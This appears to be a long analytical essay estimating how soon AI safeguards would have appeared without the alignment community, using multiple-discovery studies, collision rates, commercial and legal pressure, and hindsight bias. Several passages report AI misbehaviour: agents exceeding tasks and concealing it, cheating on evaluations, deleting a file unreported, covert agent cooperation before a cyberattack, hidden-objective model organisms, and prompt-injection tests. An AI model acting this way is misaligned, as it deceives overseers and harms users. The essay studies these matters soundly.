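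This separation makes it unlikely that ethics researchers would have filled a gap quickly, especially as research tends to have less impact when people move far from their earlier work. It also suggests that most ethics research would have been much the same without the safety field. However, both studies cover a period when safety researchers were already active. If nobody else had been working on misuse of language models, more ethics researchers might have taken it up. The studies also can't be used to compare the alignment community with academic machine-learning safety, because both studies group them under one label.

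### Size and replaceability

A large group can be easy to replace if many others are working on the same thing. Suppose a group of 500 researchers works on one safeguard and a group of five works on another, and each safeguard is needed for three years. Many others also work on the first safeguard, so without the 500 its rediscovery rate would be 60% a year. Almost nobody else works on the second, so without the five its rate would be 10%. By the formula for expected years lost, we would lose 1.56 years of protection without the 500 and 2.71 without the five. A headcount would therefore rank the two groups in the wrong order.

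Adding up researchers also assumes that their work is interchangeable. One of Leech's commenters noted that this holds when two lines of research are substitutes, such as two competing ways of supervising an advanced model. It fails when both are necessary. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is of limited use if a simple trick gets around the refusal, and many more papers on refusal would not make up for having nobody who studies such tricks.

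Papers are also a poor guide to what companies use. In the 2026 classification, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 657 papers. Monitoring has 53, and control, the design of protections meant to hold even if the model works against them, has 9. Yet OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use. Silva found that only 0.8% of safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, so even a complete list of the literature would rarely show which ideas had reached a product, or how much later they would have done so without the people who wrote the papers.

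## Estimating how soon someone else would have got there

Older sciences offer better evidence on this than AI does, because historians and economists have spent a century studying multiple discoveries there, which are findings that two or more people reach independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both worked out natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for the telephone at almost the same time. If such cases are common, other people would soon have produced most of what any one community produced.

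### Why a list of examples gives no rate

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled about 150 multiple discoveries. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton later worked from 264 cases, and that Simonton reached 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton's conclusion that multiple discoveries are the normal case and that discoveries made only once need a special explanation.

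The lists can't support that conclusion because they don't include the total number of discoveries. The 150 cases would be half of all discoveries if there had been 300, but one in a thousand if there had been 150,000. The lists also leave out everyone who worked on a problem and failed. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, acknowledged this second gap and used it to warn funders that if they try to avoid duplication by paying only one team per problem, a discovery that looked inevitable while many people were working on it may no longer be inevitable.

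Newer lists are much longer but have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers that later work had largely cited in place of an earlier paper, and treated papers that replaced the same one as versions of the same breakthrough. They conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions. One of their examples is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who reworked Gödel's incompleteness theorems by different routes at about the same time. But two papers can replace the same predecessor and still be useful for different things, so this method probably counts too many papers as equivalent.

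They also found that the number of co-discoverers per idea has a long tail in all four of their datasets, meaning that a few ideas had far more co-discoverers than the rest. If every idea had the same chance of rediscovery, the numbers would cluster around an average. An average rate of rediscovery, even a well-measured one, may therefore be badly wrong for a particular safeguard.

### Measuring how often researchers collide

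To get a rate, we need a sample of projects chosen without knowing whether a rival existed. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966 and published the results as *Competition in Science* (1974). More than 60% had lost at least one discovery to someone who published first, but that figure covers whole careers. For our purpose, the better figure is the 1.2% who had already been beaten to publication on their current project, which is only about 23 people if everyone answered. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy assumes that they were on average halfway through their projects, and so doubles the figure to about 2.5% per project.

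Structural biology has much better records. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication, so the deposits show who had finished before learning of a rival. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. A project had a 2.9% chance of losing to a rival between deposit and release.

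In one of these races, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme complex on March 27, 2013. A team at Leiden University deposited an almost identical structure a week later, although it had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team. Irvine's structure came out in June and Leiden's in August, so without the Irvine team, the first structure would have come out two months later.

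Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for new technical words instead. They built a vocabulary from the field's papers up to 2006, then searched for words that entered it between 2007 and 2011. By Clancy's account, 3,488 new words appeared again in a later year, and 197 of these (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Painter and colleagues examined five words that appeared in every later year and judged that 19 of the 22 papers introducing them had done so independently.

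This is weak evidence of rediscovery, because papers can use the same word without reporting the same finding. One of the papers that introduced "triglyceride" in 2009 was about the lungs of rats and another was about metabolic disease in Samoans, and neither team would have produced the other's result.

Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013, the United States granted a patent to the first person to invent something, so its patent office held a proceeding, called an interference, when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compares 1,329 interference decisions with 6.3 million successful applications and gets about 0.02%, even when he counts every decision as a true case of simultaneous invention. But this method misses many rivals, because an inventor who finds an existing patent has good reason to give up before filing.

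To allow for later reinvention, Clancy also looks at patents that examiners cited when rejecting a later application as not new. About 14% of patents were cited in such a rejection over roughly a decade. At most 57% of these rejections ended the application, which leaves at most about 8% of patents a decade, or 0.8% a year. Some of the applicants had probably copied the earlier patent, and other people who could have reinvented it never tried because they had seen it.

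### From a rate to a waiting time

A collision rate measures how often a rival finishes while the first team is still at work. To turn it into a waiting time, Clancy imagines that the first team gives up and that a rival's chance of publishing stays the same every year. If that chance is 2% a year, the formula used for a missing safeguard, (1 − h)^D, gives a 67% probability that nobody has published after 20 years. At 3% a year, the probability is 54%. If the 2–3% risk instead covers a whole two-year project, the yearly chance is halved and the probability rises to 74–82%. On these figures, most papers would still have no replacement after 20 years.

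But Hill and Stein's 2.9%, the best of the measurements behind the 2–3%, covers only the time between deposit and release, usually two to six months, so it isn't a yearly rate. If the risk stays constant, the yearly rate is about 6% for a six-month wait and 16% for a two-month wait. A rough check using a subset of their data gives a lower figure. In that subset, 979 teams lost after depositing and another 1,778 lost after collecting data but before depositing. Scaling up the 2.9% to include the earlier losses gives about 8% over a project of roughly two years, or 4% a year. This is probably too low, because teams that abandoned their projects before depositing don't appear in the data.

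The table shows the results of the same calculation for the whole range. The second column is the time by which someone else has an even chance of having made the discovery.

| Yearly rate | Even chance by | Still unfound after 5 years | Still unfound after 20 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 86 years | 96% | 85% | patents, later reinvention |
| 2% | 34 years | 90% | 67% | papers, low |
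| 3% | 23 years | 86% | 54% | papers, high |
| 6% | 11 years | 73% | 29% | proteins, six-month wait |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 59% | 12% | an important idea, illustrative |
| 16% | 4 years | 42% | 3% | proteins, two-month wait |

All these waiting times assume a constant rate, but a new instrument or dataset can prompt several teams to work on a problem at once. If none succeeds, they may lose interest, and the wait is then longer than the table's estimate.

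Observed waits for a reinvention vary just as much. *Re-inventing Willis* tabulates mathematical models that several people invented separately. Yule published one in 1925, Fermi reinvented it in 1949, and Huberman and Adamic reinvented it again in 1999. These gaps can't be used to estimate the average wait, because a table of reinventions can't include ideas that nobody found again.

### Ideas that look important in advance

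Clancy includes the 10% rate because researchers crowd into problems that look promising rather than choosing at random. In the protein data, the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Structures that teams raced to solve also earned more citations over five years, averaging 26 against 17 for the others.

From this, Clancy concludes that when people can see beforehand that an idea will matter, others would probably find it without the original discoverer. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards can be just as valuable, but few people are working on them, so a long time may pass before anyone else tries.

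How soon another group would have built a safeguard depends on whether that group could see why it mattered. When alignment researchers build a protection for later models, they see its importance in advance, but almost nobody who might replace them does. An estimator should therefore find out what the remaining groups believed at the time, and use a low rate of discovery if they saw no problem to solve.

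### When a whole community is missing

Collision rates are measured on individual projects, so they may not apply when hundreds of people disappear at once. A few historical episodes are closer to that case.

During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists from the two sides rarely met at conferences until well after the war. In a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger that Clancy summarises, the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. The study also found that before 1914, the title of an American paper was about as similar to those of its closest counterparts from Germany and its allies as to those from the United States. The similarity to enemy papers then declined every year until the war ended, and it did not fully recover. The two sides were evidently not making the same discoveries in parallel. However,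 some of the divergence may have come from wartime demands on research rather than from isolation, and titles reveal a paper's topic better than its results.

Soviet mathematics was isolated for longer. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold opened a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped him with it.

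Yet Borjas and Doran, whose study Clancy draws on for this history, found that the total output of papers and the citations to them changed little when Soviet mathematicians became available. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the border, or Americans had found them independently. American mathematicians may also have found other things of equal value. To help separate these explanations, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never left the country and counting how many had an American equivalent.

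When Nazi Germany dismissed Jewish and politically unwanted scientists, their departments lost them outright. Fabian Waldinger, an economist who co-wrote the wartime study, found that these departments were still producing less decades later. But many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so this is evidence about how departments recover, not about how long the world would have waited for the same discoveries.

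After star life scientists died, outsiders made up for the lost papers within five years, which seems to suggest shorter delays, but they took the work in new directions. Without the safety community, the field might likewise have produced plenty of papers but few of the same safeguards. These episodes are therefore a reason to expect a longer delay from losing a whole community than from losing a single project, but we can't estimate the delay in years from any of them.

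### Looking for rivals who nearly got there

Searching the history of a single discovery for rivals often gives a better estimate than using an average. The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes this as a test of counterfactual impact. The discoverer mattered little if other people made the discovery at about the same time or were close to it, but probably mattered a great deal if nobody was close.

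Wentworth compares two breakthroughs at Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm, in the late 1940s. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor. They and their colleague William Shockley worried that semiconductor researchers elsewhere, such as those at Purdue University, would beat them to it. Within months, Shockley produced a quite different design. Several people were evidently able to solve the problem, so if Bardeen and Brattain had not built a transistor, someone else would have done so soon.

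Unlike the transistor, which solved a problem many people were already asking about, information theory addressed a question that few people had seen before Claude Shannon. He showed that any communication channel has a single capacity, measurable in bits, whatever kind of signal it carries. Engineers had assumed that different signals needed different equipment. The closest earlier work was about 20 years old and lacked the central idea, and Wentworth knows of nobody else who was near it.

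One critic took no strong view on how big an advance the theory was, but doubted that its absence would have delayed anything practical. The critic's example was error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, published the first efficient one in 1950. It uses seven bits to send four bits of data. The critic pointed out that anyone could send the four bits twice, each time with a simple check bit, for a total of ten. The critic also argued that engineers working on the first digital computers could have found Hamming's code by trial and error. Wentworth replied that nobody else found it for at least five years, and that such codes would have been useful on noisy telegraph lines in the previous century.

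Wentworth has the better evidence about the theory, but the critic's point matters for safeguards. Even if nobody is close to an elegant method, several groups may be close to a cruder one that would work well enough. The search therefore has to include substitutes that would have protected users about as well.

Another weakness of the test is that inventors' fears are a poor measure of how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely a competitor was to beat them to publication on a very promising project they had finished. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure for comparable projects was about 8%. The worries at Bell Labs are therefore weaker evidence than Shockley's second design.

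Rivals can also be missing from the record, because researchers who see that someone else has published usually stop or change course. In the protein data, teams that lost the race before depositing their structures took 1.4 years longer to finish than those that lost afterwards. They tended to add further structures and write more about what the protein does. A historian who looked only for identical papers from the same year would miss them. For a safeguard, an evaluator could look for such teams by reading papers from the following two years and asking the researchers when they began and what they changed.

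A rival team's work is evidence that a discovery would have come soon anyway only if that team would still have been doing the work without the community in question. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports 64 simultaneous discoveries among 80 papers checked by hand, but in 30 of the 64, the same people had spread one finding over several publications. Similarly, if two alignment teams that shared funders and drafts reached the same result, that is poor evidence that anyone outside the alignment community was close to it.

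### Adapting the rates to AI

An estimate of how long a safeguard for language models took to invent should count from when a good enough model became available to the people who might have invented it. Nobody could have tested a filter for chatbot conversations before there were chatbots, so the lack of such a filter in 2010 isn't evidence of how hard it was to invent.

That model is usually not the most advanced one. In a 2026 forum analysis, a language model scored 477 AI safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 by how much their main result depended on frontier models. Only 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model. Another 33% benefited from stronger models but also showed their main result on weaker ones, and the remaining 64% used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed a frontier model. By area, the share was highest in monitoring and control, at 8.9%.

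So many people outside the few companies with the best models could make the same discoveries, but only once adequate models exist. One study that the analysis classed as not needing a frontier model used a small version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so nobody could have run that experiment in 2019. The share of work that needed only weaker models or none fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in that year, when capable chat models had become widely available. The analyst checked only ten of the scores by hand and agreed with five, though none of the disagreements involved the top category. The dataset also leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, which probably depends most on frontier models.

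The short history of these models weakens the search for near-misses. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the yearly chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. It starts by treating every possible value as equally likely, and after n years without the event it gives 1/(n + 2). For information theory, 20 years without a rival gives 1/22, or about 5%. For a safeguard that appeared one year after the first suitable model, it gives 1/3. The rule gives 1/2 with no evidence, so a year without a rival provides very little evidence.

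The number of capable groups is the other large difference. Suppose each group has a chance p of producing the safeguard in a given year, and there are n groups working independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

h = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, an illustrative figure, the yearly rate is 5% with one group, 14% with three, 30% with seven and 60% with eighteen. Removing a community's groups and recalculating gives an estimate of the effect of its absence. If five of twenty groups belonged to the community, the rate falls from 64% to 54%, which barely matters. If eighteen did, it falls to 10%. The relevant count is of groups working on the topic in the year in question, and for most safety topics that count was far smaller in 2017 than it is now.

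The groups are never fully independent. AI researchers read the same preprints and follow the same fashions, so they may all pursue an idea or all ignore it. If several well-funded companies could see that they needed a safeguard, a starting range of 30% to 60% seems reasonable for the chance each year that someone else would have developed it. Several groups would probably invent it independently soon after the first suitable model appeared. If only the missing community saw the need, 5% to 15% a year is more plausible until an incident or a customer changes the others' minds. These ranges are judgements, and any evidence about a particular safeguard should replace them.

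Fast publication can raise the rate because a group that lacks one piece of a method may find it in a preprint within weeks. But this doesn't help if the missing community would have written the preprint. Suppose a safeguard needs two ideas, both from the missing community, and other people would have a 10% chance each year of finding each one. The chance of finding a given idea within five years is 41%. If the two searches are independent, the chance of finding both is 0.41 × 0.41, or 17%. It is higher if finding the first idea makes the second more obvious, and lower if nobody can start on the second until the first is known.

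## Allowing for commercial pressure

Which of these rates to use depends largely on whether companies had their own reasons to want the safeguard. A company that loses customers over a fault will pay someone to fix it, even if no outside researcher has studied it.

### Three questions about incentives

An estimator can judge the commercial incentive for a safeguard by asking:

- Does it make the product more useful?
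- Does the company bear the harm if it is missing?
- Can people see the harm before it is catastrophic?

The 30% to 60% range applies if all the answers were yes at the time, and the 5% to 15% range applies if they were all no. The answers change over time, so each one needs a date. For example, lawsuits filed in 2026 can't be the reason a company built something in 2022.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to stop their chatbots from abusing users. Customers prefer a polite assistant, and the training that makes a model polite also makes it better at following instructions. The company takes the blame for failures, as Microsoft did when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Users also post screenshots of insults within hours, so the company learns about the problem long before anything catastrophic happens.

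Commercial pressure gives companies only a weak reason to check models for hidden goals. Such a check looks for signs that a model is behaving well only because doing so serves some other goal. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. A customer would notice little benefit from such checks, because a model that conceals its goal well does the same job as an honest one until it acts on the goal. The checks still have some commercial value, since a bank may refuse to give sensitive work to a model it can't trust.

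The company would bear only part of the harm. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups brought against five AI companies, cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. A check that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would save society ten times what it cost, but would save the company only a tenth of that cost.

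The harm from hidden goals is partly visible in advance. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to conceal what it had done. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. This evidence gives companies more reason to look for hidden goals than they had in 2020. However, it covers only the agents that someone caught, and a model that waited for a good opportunity would give no such warning. I would use a rate near 5% for the years before these incidents and a higher rate for the years since.

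### What companies chose to study

Delaney, Guest and Williams made a similar judgement for a whole field in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They sorted the papers into eleven areas and asked whether work in each would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. They used the answers to predict where companies would do more research.

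| Area | Papers | Expected change in company research |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback | 31 | no large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | no large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | no large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | no large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | some increase |
| Honesty | 3 | some increase |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | some increase |
| Control | 0 | some increase |
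| Safety by design | 2 | continued neglect |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | continued neglect |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | continued neglect |

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it. They do little to improve a product, and news of a deceptive model might alarm the public. A company that demonstrates a flaw in its own technology may also be easier to sue for negligence, so liability can discourage companies from looking for flaws.

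Multi-agent safety deals with failures that arise when AI systems interact. If systems from several developers cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, which weakens each developer's incentive to prevent it. Safety by design means replacing deep learning with methods that offer stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs that a system stays below a given level of risk. This work could take many years to produce useful results.

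The counts are less reliable than the reasoning. Delaney and colleagues found papers partly by searching titles for keywords and counted only those whose first author worked at the company, so they missed relevant DeepMind work on multi-agent behaviour. They also suspected that companies keep much robustness research private because publishing it could help attackers.

The forecast for model organisms has largely proved wrong. Delaney and colleagues allowed that Anthropic, which pioneered the approach, might continue anyway, and it did, running the concealed-objective experiment among others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. OpenAI took up the approach too. In June 2025 its researchers followed up a result from an outside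 alignment group by fine-tuning models on deliberately bad advice to see how misbehaviour spreads.

The companies still appear to neglect safety by design. The safeguards in their 2026 release documents are all additions to deep-learning models. By 2024, however, the British government had committed £59 million to research on guaranteed safety. The prediction of more work on control, meaning protection against an uncooperative model, looks right, since OpenAI now monitors how its staff use its models.

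Multi-agent safety is harder to judge. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents communicated and collaborated before they attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The incident shows that the problem was real, but not how much research companies had done on it. It also rules out unclear ownership as a reason for neglect, because all the agents belonged to one company.

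*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) later examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when systems are in use, such as persuasion, medical and financial advice or false statements, although some of these had already led to lawsuits. The study used different categories, so it can't settle the forecasts above.

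That seems to contradict the incentive test, since users can see bad medical advice and a company can be sued for it. But the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Product teams also have a reason not to publish their fixes, since a paper might help someone suing the company. A lack of company papers on safeguards that protect ordinary users is therefore weak evidence that companies aren't working on them.

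### Which safeguards the lawsuits reach

Legal pressure on OpenAI grew quickly in 2026. In June, Florida became the first state to sue, alleging among other things that the company failed to warn users about self-harm, violence and addiction (State AG Report, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Eight more states sued in October, arguing that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (KSHB 41, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

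These are allegations, but such claims can be very expensive. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers and social media, which included stronger child-safety measures. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, and OpenAI likewise wants any new policies to cover the whole industry. A company that has to pay for a safeguard has reason to want its rivals to pay for it too, so pressure on one developer can spread a safeguard to others.

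The lawsuits most directly affect protections for children and vulnerable adults: parental controls, age-appropriate responses, reminders to take a break, and training models not to flatter users or give advice on self-harm. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, two months after Florida sued. The company was already facing private lawsuits and had probably started work earlier, so the Florida case may have had little effect on the timing. In October, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. Legal pressure can therefore speed up the release of a safeguard without ensuring that it works well.

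The states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked into other companies and lied to users. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a further suit, filed in November, which alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims and developed models that could endanger the public. Companies are therefore now under pressure to contain and monitor agents, but the states applied this pressure only after agents had attacked Hugging Face. It gives companies much less reason to check for hidden goals that no model has yet acted on. In their complaint, the four advocacy groups try to close this gap by asking a court to restrain the companies before worse harm occurs.

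### Pressure that the community created

That complaint also shows why we can't just assume that commercial and legal pressure would have existed anyway. The plaintiffs include the Alliance for Secure AI, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is one of the organisations representing them. As evidence, Platkin LLP quotes warnings from the companies' leaders, including Sam Altman's 2015 statement that AI would probably end the world and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly. Without the alignment community, some of these plaintiffs, lawyers and warnings might not have been there. But another plaintiff, the consumer group Public Citizen, was suing companies long before AI was a widespread concern.

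The same problem affects laws and companies. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a year before the state passed a milder one. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three companies they studied. They left the companies' values out of their forecasts because they couldn't tell how values would affect the choice of research. The forecast for model organisms may have failed because of this omission, or because deception became a practical problem for companies sooner than expected.

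The state lawsuits depend less on the community, because they rest on ordinary consumer-protection law and states had already used the same approach against social media companies. But Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", a phrase that is hard to imagine in a consumer case without years of public argument about AI risk.

To deal with this circularity, an estimator can calculate the delay twice. The first calculation removes only the community's research and keeps all the pressure on companies. The second also removes the indirect path, which is the pressure that the community created.

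As an illustration, suppose that four sources of pressure could each lead a company to build a particular safeguard. The yearly chances are 20% from customers, 10% from consumer-protection suits, 10% from AI safety laws and 15% from safety-minded founders. If the four work independently, the yearly rate is:

h = 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85) = 45%

If the safety laws and the founders' concern came entirely from the community, removing them leaves:

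h = 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

The table applies the earlier formulas to a safeguard that companies need for five years. The middle row assumes half the pressure from laws and founders would have existed anyway, which cuts those two chances to 5% and 7.5%.

| What is missing | Yearly rate | Still missing after 5 years | Expected years lost out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community's research only | 45% | 5% | 2.11 |
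| Also half of the pressure from laws and founders | 37% | 10% | 2.45 |
| Also all of that pressure | 28% | 19% | 2.88 |

The indirect path adds up to 0.77 years here, about a third of the direct effect. It could add more if the sources of pressure reinforce each other, for instance if founders' warnings also make customers more cautious. It would add almost nothing for a safeguard against abusive output, because customers alone would give companies enough reason to build one.

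Which end of the range to use depends on the question. An estimate of how much the community has mattered over its whole history should include the indirect path. A funder deciding whether to support one more research project should usually leave it out, because that decision can't affect laws already passed or who founded Anthropic. If alignment researchers get credit for safeguards that product teams built under pressure from safety laws, academics should also get credit for any pressure their published attacks created.

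### Developers with weaker ties

Measuring the community's effect would be better than assuming these numbers. Developers with weaker ties to the alignment community could serve as a comparison group. If their models are just as well protected, the community's influence inside the other companies may not have mattered much.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has data for such a comparison, in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Across 20 models and 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and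 Anthropic, the two companies with perhaps the closest ties to the community.

But the differences within companies are as large as those between them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in about 63% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, compared with about 1% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's place in the comparison would therefore depend almost entirely on which of its models the estimator picked. The rates are also imprecise, with a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

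The developers are also hard to sort by their ties to the community. The two worst results came from Google and from Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Yet Google's AI laboratory has had ties to the community since its founding, and Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, cheated less than both, in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

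The order also changes with the hazard. When Gray Swan tested whether attackers could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. CyberScoop reports that the British institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that its researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques are responsible. If so, developers' choices matter, but we can't tell from this which community's ideas shaped them.

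Even with perfect measurements, the comparison would underestimate the effect of losing a community, because every developer can copy published methods. Suppose alignment researchers publish a safeguard in 2022 and a developer with no ties to them copies it in 2023. The observed gap is one year. But if that developer would have needed until 2027 to invent the safeguard alone, the community's work let it adopt the safeguard four years earlier, which the comparison doesn't measure.

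Copying does make the comparison useful for studying adoption. Once a method is public, every developer has the idea, so those that don't use it must lack something else, such as money, skilled staff or motivation. If well-funded developers with weak ties leave a cheap, published safeguard unused for years, commercial pressure alone was probably not enough to get it adopted.

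## Correcting for hindsight and for the judge's own loyalties

The yearly rates for rivals and for commercial pressure are judgements, and everyone who makes them today already knows which safeguards worked. Most people who know enough to make them also belong to one of the communities or fund its work. Psychologists have studied both problems in other settings, and their results suggest how to collect these judgements.

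### How knowing the outcome moves a probability

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains.

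Every reader then gave a probability to each of four outcomes. One group had only the passage. Four other groups each saw an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of them believed something false. Fischhoff asked all the groups to judge from the information in the passage. These are the average answers from the English-speaking students:

| Outcome | Readers with no outcome | Readers who believed it had happened |
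|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

This group showed larger shifts than most. Across all four events Fischhoff used, the shift averaged 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Readers also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats.

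Fischhoff then told new readers an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points. In a related study, people estimated the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Interviews with researchers are therefore better for establishing when a project began than for establishing how likely its success seemed at the time.

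Some of the shift may be reasonable. If one team builds a safeguard, that is evidence the problem was solvable, so an assessor should raise the estimated chance that others could have solved it. But people can't tell how much knowing the outcome has changed their estimates.

Later replications have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the "as if you didn't know" version with 890 people and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, lists a second failure from 2024, but that study's title and reported result are so similar to the Brazilian study's that the two may share data.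 The bias is probably real, but its size in short, neutral stories is uncertain.

Patent law offers evidence that bears more directly on rediscovery. In the United States, nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to an ordinary skilled person at the time, so courts must judge in hindsight how easily someone else could have reached it. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* describes experiments in which mock jurors read about a technical problem and the existing technology, and some also read one sentence revealing the invention. A product for teaching baseball seemed obvious to 34% of those who hadn't seen the solution and to 71% of those who had. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%.

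*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) found that jury instructions describing hindsight bias and telling jurors to avoid it made no significant difference. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (Zura, 2006) adds that jurors were as biased deciding together as alone, and that patent examiners did only slightly better. Expertise and discussion are therefore unlikely to prevent hindsight bias in people judging the history of AI safeguards.

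### Obvious successes and forgotten failures

Hindsight reduces the credit that inventors get for a successful safeguard. Every leading model is now trained in some way on human preferences, so it is hard to imagine a developer not doing this, even though people still dispute what anyone predicted about RLHF. An assessor who finds a method obvious will overestimate the rediscovery rate and therefore underestimate the delay.

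Hindsight bias may most reduce the credit given to contributions that nobody else was close to making. In Fischhoff's experiments, the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more a report that it had happened raised estimates of its probability. Part of this pattern may be noise, because an initial estimate that was too low by chance would make the increase look larger.

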